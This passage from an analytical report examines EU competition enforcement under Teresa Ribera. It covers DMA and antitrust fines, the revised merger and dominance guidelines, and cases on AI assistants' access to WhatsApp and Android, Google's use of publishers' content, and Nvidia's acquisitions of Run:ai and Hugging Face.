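Two weeks later, Ribera took the argument to the US, where she met the chief executives of Google, Amazon and Meta and reportedly told them that the rules for the largest platforms were not negotiable (Hirst and Crofts (2026), in *EU antitrust chief uses US visit to warn against power politics*). In Washington on 27 March, she told an audience of competition lawyers that the DMA had nothing to do with trade or non-tariff barriers. She said its goal was compliance, "not fining people", and praised the process in which officials and a company work out exactly what the company must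 do. But she said this depended on "sincere engagement" rather than permanent circumvention (Hirst and Crofts (2026), in *Ribera defends EU DMA against bias, user experience criticism*). Before leaving, she said the EU would "stand firm" if anyone challenged its sovereign right to regulate.

She heard criticism from Europeans as well as Americans. Benoît Cœuré, the head of France's competition authority, told the same conference that he knew no one in Europe who could explain how the DMA and the EU's other digital laws fit together.

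In Brussels on 17 June, Ribera described AI as a problem of political power. She said that economic, technological and informational power were gathering in the same few hands, and that AI was accelerating the trend. She asked whether democratic societies were comfortable depending on a handful of private companies for technologies that influence public debate. Vestager had raised a similar worry in February 2024, but Ribera added a concern about which country controls the technology. Days before the speech, the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Mythos, its most advanced model, for national-security reasons. MLex (2026) reported Ribera as saying that such restrictions showed how quickly technological dependence can become a strategic weakness. Access returned on 1 July, but the episode gave her an example of the risks of dependence that didn't involve a company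 behaving badly.

Arguing for sovereignty is awkward for Ribera because she must also show that she treats American companies fairly. A month before, she had called for "buying European solutions" and supporting Europe's digital industries (Agence Europe's *Teresa Ribera says EU must build its own European public digital infrastructure*). These positions are compatible because industrial policy may favour European suppliers while competition law treats all companies alike, but a US official could still cite her remarks as evidence of protectionism.

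Teresa Ribera devoted her whole speech at Fordham University in New York on 17 September 2026 to AI. She said that "since the start of my mandate" a key aim had been to stop large technology companies from using their past dominance to gain power in AI. Her first speech had hardly mentioned AI, so this probably describes the cases she later opened better than the priorities she announced at the start.

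### Did the pressure change enforcement?

The Commission fined large technology companies at least four times in Ribera's first 20 months, despite the threats:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million |
| September 2025 | Google (advertising technology) | Antitrust rules | €2.95 billion |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million |

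The fines on Apple and Meta were the first under the DMA. They came about a month after the law's 12-month target for such investigations, and were much smaller than the antitrust fines of €1.8 billion and €798 million that the Commission had imposed on the same two companies in 2024. *A new approach to competition policy* says that the DMA fines were "thought to have been calibrated" to avoid provoking Washington. That is an inference, and the fines might have been small for other reasons. The DMA's duties had applied only since March 2024, so the infringements were short, and the Commission might have been cautious with the first fines under a new law anyway. Meta later agreed to give EU users a choice about personalised advertising, so the Commission got a change in conduct despite the small fine.

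There is better evidence of interference in the €2.95 billion fine against Google. The Commission held it back for a few days in September 2025, reportedly after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns about relations with the US. The episode shows that trade officials could delay a competition decision. But the fine was still large and came less than two weeks after Trump's August threat, and Ribera left open forcing Google to sell part of its advertising business.

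The DMA case against Google is harder to judge. The Commission opened its first DMA investigations of Google in March 2024, on the same day as those of Apple and Meta, and still hadn't finished them two years later. *Handelsblatt* reported that von der Leyen had asked for fines to wait, but long negotiations over compliance could also explain the delay, especially as Ribera prefers to settle such cases through dialogue. The delay ended by July 2026, when the Commission fined Google more than it had fined Apple and Meta together.

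Trade concerns therefore seem to have affected the timing of at least one decision, but nobody has shown that they reduced a particular fine or ended a case. Outsiders also can't see the investigations that officials decided not to propose, where pressure might have had more effect.

### Mergers and the argument over scale

The demand for European champions led the Commission to replace its merger guidelines. The guidelines for mergers between competitors dated from 2004, and those for other mergers, such as between a supplier and its customer, dated from 2008. Ribera's department held a consultation on replacing them from May to September 2025 and published a draft on 30 April 2026. The Commission adopted the final text in December, and it applies to mergers notified from 1 January 2027.

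Under the EU's revised merger guidelines, officials will give more weight to innovation, investment, resilience and the advantages of scale, including benefits that take longer to appear. The legal test is still whether a deal would significantly harm competition. The guidelines also set out an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving research projects or innovative start-ups, and include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions, in which a company buys a young rival to remove a future threat (EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026)).

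Ribera told López Plana that the timing of benefits is difficult because the harm from a merger, such as higher prices, tends to come immediately, while the benefits may take years. Officials who count only early benefits may block a deal that would have paid for a better network or product, but if they count distant ones, they may approve a deal that raises prices now in return for an investment the company never makes. She wants companies to discuss the likely advantages and problems with officials from the start, so that hopeless deals can stop early.

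Critics of the change fear that companies will find it too easy to promise future benefits, and the law firm Weil did see "new opportunities to frame pro-competitive narratives" for deals in the draft (*Scale on up*, 2026). The consumer organisation BEUC thinks the old system was already too weak. Barbini and Renié argued on its blog that mergers have on average reduced innovation and increased markups, the gap between a company's prices and its costs (*Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, 2026). If they are right, giving more credit for innovation could make the problem worse.

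Those who see the reform as modernisation say the old approach was too static and too focused on price. This was a common complaint even before Draghi, according to Mondaq's *The draft revised EU merger guidelines* (2026). They can also point to the draft's tighter rules for acquisitions by dominant companies, which Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) noted. Guillaume Loriot, DG Competition's deputy head for mergers, has said the new factors won't displace price competition.

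Over the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed, 95% of them without conditions (The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026)). This makes it hard to blame merger control for Europe's lack of large technology companies. The figures leave out deals that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal, but only a large number of such deals would change that conclusion.

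Von der Leyen said the final text would help European companies become "global champions", while Ribera warned that it was not a blank cheque for creating oligopolies or monopolies, a phrase she had used since at least May (El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026)). The text allows for either emphasis. Whether it weakens merger control will depend on how much proof officials demand of benefits expected years later, and the first decisions under it won't come until 2027.

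For AI, the guidance on killer acquisitions is probably the most relevant part. But the guidelines apply only to mergers the Commission can review, so they would not have helped it with Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

### A softer text on abuse of dominance

On 3 September 2026 the Commission also adopted its first full guidelines on when dominant companies break Article 102 by excluding competitors. The draft dated from August 2024, when Vestager was still in office. It would have let officials presume harm from five kinds of conduct, including exclusive supply contracts and some forms of tying, in which a company makes customers take one product to get another. The dominant company would then have had to prove that its conduct could not exclude competitors.

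After heavy criticism in the consultation, the Commission softened that approach, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026). It also restored a "soft safe harbour", which gives companies with low market shares some assurance that officials won't treat them as dominant. Lawyers at Freshfields still thought the guidelines made it easier for the Commission to intervene, because they emphasise the court rulings that help it and play down those that constrain it.

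Weakening the presumptions is a clearer retreat than anything in the fines, but companies and their lawyers had objected to them on legal grounds, and there is no evidence that Washington caused the change. Ribera promised the next day that enforcement would be "relevant and sharp" and apply equally to companies from anywhere (Hirst (2026), in *EU competition chief promises 'sharp' antitrust enforcement with new guidelines*). The change could matter for AI because DG Competition's staff had identified exclusive contracts and tying as two of the main risks in AI markets. Her officials will now need more evidence to prove such a case against a dominant AI company or cloud provider.

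## What has Ribera done about AI markets and AI deals?

Under Ribera, the Commission has moved from asking questions to changing how AI products reach users. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp free of charge, and in July it told Google to open Android to them. It also opened a formal case on Google's use of publishers' content. It has done less about AI deals. It cleared Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai without conditions, and it may have no power to review Nvidia's much larger purchase of Hugging Face unless a member state refers the deal.

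### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline, for example, might use it to answer passengers' questions. Until October 2025, AI developers could also use it to let people chat with outside AI assistants inside WhatsApp. Meta's terms placed no limits on general-purpose assistants, and access was free.

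On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants, which left only its own, Meta AI. Complaints came from the developer of the Poke.com assistant, from the French start-up Agentik and from a Spanish rival, GDN Online reported. The Commission opened a formal antitrust case on 4 December and warned Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March Meta let its rivals back in, but for a fee. The Commission sent further objections on 15 April, saying that the fee had the same effect as the ban, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

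The Commission issued the order on 9 June. Meta had five working days to restore access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before 15 October, and must keep those terms until the Commission reaches a final decision, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order expires in June 2029 if the case is still open. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

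The Commission's theory is that Meta is using its strength in consumer messaging to shut rivals out of the market for AI assistants. It found that "at first sight" Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. The European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) described WhatsApp as an important way for AI assistants to reach consumers. Without access to it, smaller developers might never gain enough users to challenge the large ones.

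The alleged abuse is that Meta refused other companies access to infrastructure it had developed for them and previously kept open. That wording matters because EU courts usually make a dominant company share its property only if competitors can't do without it. In a February 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice held that this condition doesn't apply to a platform that the company built for others to use. If the Commission can rely on that judgment, it doesn't have to show that an AI assistant can't survive without WhatsApp, which would be hard to show because ChatGPT built its huge audience mainly through its own website and app.

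Ribera acted before the end of the case because, in her words, "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". The Commission had used interim measures only once before under its current antitrust rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Ribera told reporters that authorities had been too slow in earlier waves of technology, as Vestager had argued in 2024. Even so, the order came nearly eight months after Meta's ban, and Poke and the others went without free access for much of that time.

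Meta said it would appeal. According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), the company complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The complaint has some merit, because the order covers all rival assistants, not just the small developers the Commission is most worried about. But the order only restores terms that Meta had chosen. The dispute over the fee is harder for outsiders to judge, because Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no details.

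The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The main investigation continues. An appeal would suspend the order only if the EU courts agreed.

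### Opening Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the Commission used the DMA to tell Google how to give rival AI services the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. The DMA already required this access in general terms, and the Commission had opened specification proceedings on 27 January to spell out what Google had to do. These proceedings don't decide whether a company broke the law and can't lead to a fine, so the July decision is separate from the €890 million DMA fine Google received the same month.

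About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone. A rival assistant can already run on one as an ordinary app, but it can't do many of the things that make an assistant useful. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open, in four groups:

- **Starting the assistant.** Users will be able to call up a rival by holding the home button or speaking a wake word, even when the screen is off.
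- **Understanding the context.** With the user's consent, a rival will be able to draw on the screen, microphone, camera and data stored by other apps, for example to find a flight number during a phone call.
- **Taking action.** It will be able to send a message, change the phone's settings or work through another app in the background, such as by ordering the items on a shopping list.
- **Using the phone's resources.** It will be able to run its own AI models on the device under the same conditions as Google's, and use Google's preinstalled models on equal terms.

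Google must provide all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. When it adds something new to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to benefit in July 2027. Google must make the changes in the next major version, Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

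A second decision that day requires Google to share anonymised data from Google Search with competing search engines from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. AI chatbots that offer search also qualify for the data. Every search helps Google learn which results people find useful, and smaller companies can't collect nearly as much of that information.

Google objects to both decisions, mainly on security and privacy grounds. In July it warned that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety protections built into the hardware (Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). By late September it was appealing to the EU's General Court. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said people ask Search about medical and relationship problems, and that sharing those queries without adequate safeguards could do "irreversible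 harm" to their privacy (Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if hijacked. Gemini carries a similar risk, so the security concern is a better reason to vet rival assistants than to keep them all out. The Commission took roughly that position. For five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, it lets Google set objective security and privacy standards, and independent bodies help certify that apps meet them. Google must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027 and assess each application within four weeks.

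Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* compared the decision with the April draft and concluded that the Commission had given some control back to Google. Whether rivals get equal access may depend on how strict those standards turn out to be, because Google will write entry conditions for its own competitors.

The Commission used antitrust rules against Meta even though WhatsApp is also subject to the DMA. Hausfeld suggests that the DMA's more deliberative approach was less suitable because the infringement appeared serious and required urgent action. But both procedures took about six months to produce a decision, slightly more for Meta under antitrust rules and slightly less for Google under the DMA. Meta then had days to comply, while Google has about a year. However, Meta only had to reinstate old terms, whereas Google's engineers have to build new access to an operating system.

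Ribera announced the Google decisions jointly with Virkkunen, whose department shares enforcement of the DMA.

### Google's use of publishers' content

The Commission opened a formal antitrust case on 9 December 2025 over the material Google uses for its AI. One part concerns AI Overviews and AI Mode, two search features that draw on other people's websites. A reader who gets the answer from Google may never visit the site that supplied it.

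The Commission is concerned that publishers can't keep their pages out of AI Overviews without losing their place in Google Search, which many rely on for readers. When the case opened, publishers could tell Google not to train its Gemini models on their pages, but that setting didn't keep the pages out of AI Overviews. If Google is dominant in search, making publishers accept use in AI Overviews as a condition of appearing in Search, without appropriate payment, could be an unfair trading condition under Article 102.

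The other part concerns YouTube. People who upload videos must let Google use them, including for training AI models, and Google doesn't pay them for this. Its rules also stop competing AI developers from training on the same videos. The Commission is examining whether Google treats the people who make the content unfairly and gives itself an advantage over rival developers. Google said the case risked stifling innovation in a highly competitive market.

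The Commission has not announced a decision. Even if the Commission proves its case, a remedy will be difficult to design. A right to opt out of AI answers may do little for a single news site if its competitors stay in. A duty to pay would require someone to work out what each page contributed to an answer.

### What happened to the 2024 inquiries?

No outcome is public for either partnership inquiry that Ribera inherited from Vestager. Neither became a formal case, and the Commission doesn't have to announce that it has ended an informal inquiry.

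The inquiry into Microsoft's exclusive contract to supply OpenAI's computing power is probably moot. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal, which it gave up in October 2025. OpenAI can now buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors, which was the main issue officials had asked about. There is no evidence that the Commission's questions caused the change, which may have happened because OpenAI needed more capacity than Microsoft was ready to supply.

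The Android decision partly addresses the problem behind the questions about Gemini Nano on Samsung phones, because it lets rival models run under the same technical conditions. But phone makers can still choose which apps to preinstall and charge for doing so, so Google could pay to make Gemini the first assistant users see, and most users may never install another.

On chips, a national authority has gone further than the Commission. France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its long-running antitrust investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). In cloud computing, the Commission opened formal investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers and so be covered by the DMA. These investigations don't involve any accusation that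 either company has broken the DMA.

| Layer of the AI stack | Subject | Type of inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Formal national investigation in France |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure | Formal DMA market investigations |
| Cloud and models | Microsoft's exclusive supply of OpenAI | Questions only, no public outcome |
| Data | Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content | Formal antitrust case |
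| Models on phones | Google's Gemini Nano agreement with Samsung | Questions only, no public outcome |
| Distribution | Meta's terms for assistants on WhatsApp | Formal antitrust case with interim measures |
| Distribution | Rival assistants' access to Android | Binding DMA decision, no finding of a breach |

### Nvidia and Run:ai

Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, made software that divides work among the graphics chips in a data centre so that fewer sit idle. Nvidia, which sells most of those chips, agreed to buy Run:ai in 2024. The start-up had negligible revenue, so the deal fell below both the EU and the Italian merger thresholds.

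Italy's competition authority used its call-in power to require notification anyway, then asked the Commission to review the deal under Article 22. Vestager was still in office when the Commission accepted on 31 October 2024. This was the first referral the Commission had accepted since the Illumina/GRAIL judgment, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. On 20 December, less than three weeks after Ribera took office, the Commission cleared the deal unconditionally. It considered Nvidia likely to be dominant in data-centre graphics chips, but found that customers had other software to choose from and that Run:ai's position was not significant.

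Nvidia sued on 10 January 2025, even though it had won approval. It wants the court to annul the decision to accept the referral. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) summarises its two main arguments. Nvidia argues that Article 22 doesn't allow a referral based on a "loosely defined" power that an authority can use at its discretion after companies have agreed a deal. It also argues that Italy made its request too late. A state has 15 working days from the notification, or from when it learns of the deal if no notification is required.

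Both sides can draw on Illumina/GRAIL. It helps Nvidia because a discretionary call-in power gives companies less certainty than the Court of Justice wanted them to have, and it helps the Commission because Italy, unlike the states in that case, could review the deal under its own law. MLex's *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told* reports that Nvidia called the Commission's move another "unlawful attempt" to extend its powers at the hearing. Nine countries, including Italy, France and the Netherlands, won permission to support the Commission, while Chamber of Progress, a US technology lobby group, is supporting Nvidia (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*).

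The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, is due to rule on 16 December 2026. The losing side can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, which decided Illumina/GRAIL. If Nvidia wins on its first argument, the Commission could lose its main way of reviewing small AI acquisitions, although national authorities could still use their call-in powers to review deals themselves. If Nvidia wins only on the deadline, the main effect would be that authorities file sooner.

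### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia is meanwhile trying to buy Hugging Face, a much more important company that runs the best-known site where developers publish and download open AI models and datasets. Nvidia confirmed in early September 2026 that it would pay $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's reported annual revenue of about $150 million.

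Nvidia easily passes the worldwide part of both EU turnover tests, so the outcome depends on how much Hugging Face sells in the EU:

- **The main test** requires more than €250 million of EU turnover. Hugging Face doesn't earn that much in the whole world.
- **The alternative test** requires more than €100 million. At around $1.15 to the euro, Hugging Face would need to make over three-quarters of its sales in the EU, including more than €25 million in each of three member states. That is very unlikely for a company based in New York with customers around the world.

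On these figures, Nvidia doesn't have to notify the Commission, and Ribera can't demand a review just because the deal is important. She would need a referral from a member state that can review the deal under its own law. Italy might be able to call the deal in up to six months after it closes, as it did with Run:ai. Germany's price threshold would cover the deal only if Hugging Face has substantial operations there, a condition Inflection did not meet. The General Court will rule in time to show whether a call-in can bring this deal to the Commission.

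No referral or EU review of Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is public so far. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia already sells the chips on which most developers train and run their models. If it also owned Hugging Face, where they find those models, it could favour models tuned for its own hardware or let support for other companies' chips fall behind. It might also learn early which competing products developers were starting to use.

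Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because developers could move to another site if Hugging Face became less useful. But it could change its mind after the deal closes, because a public pledge is not a merger commitment. The Commission could make the pledge binding as a condition of approval, but only if it can review the deal.
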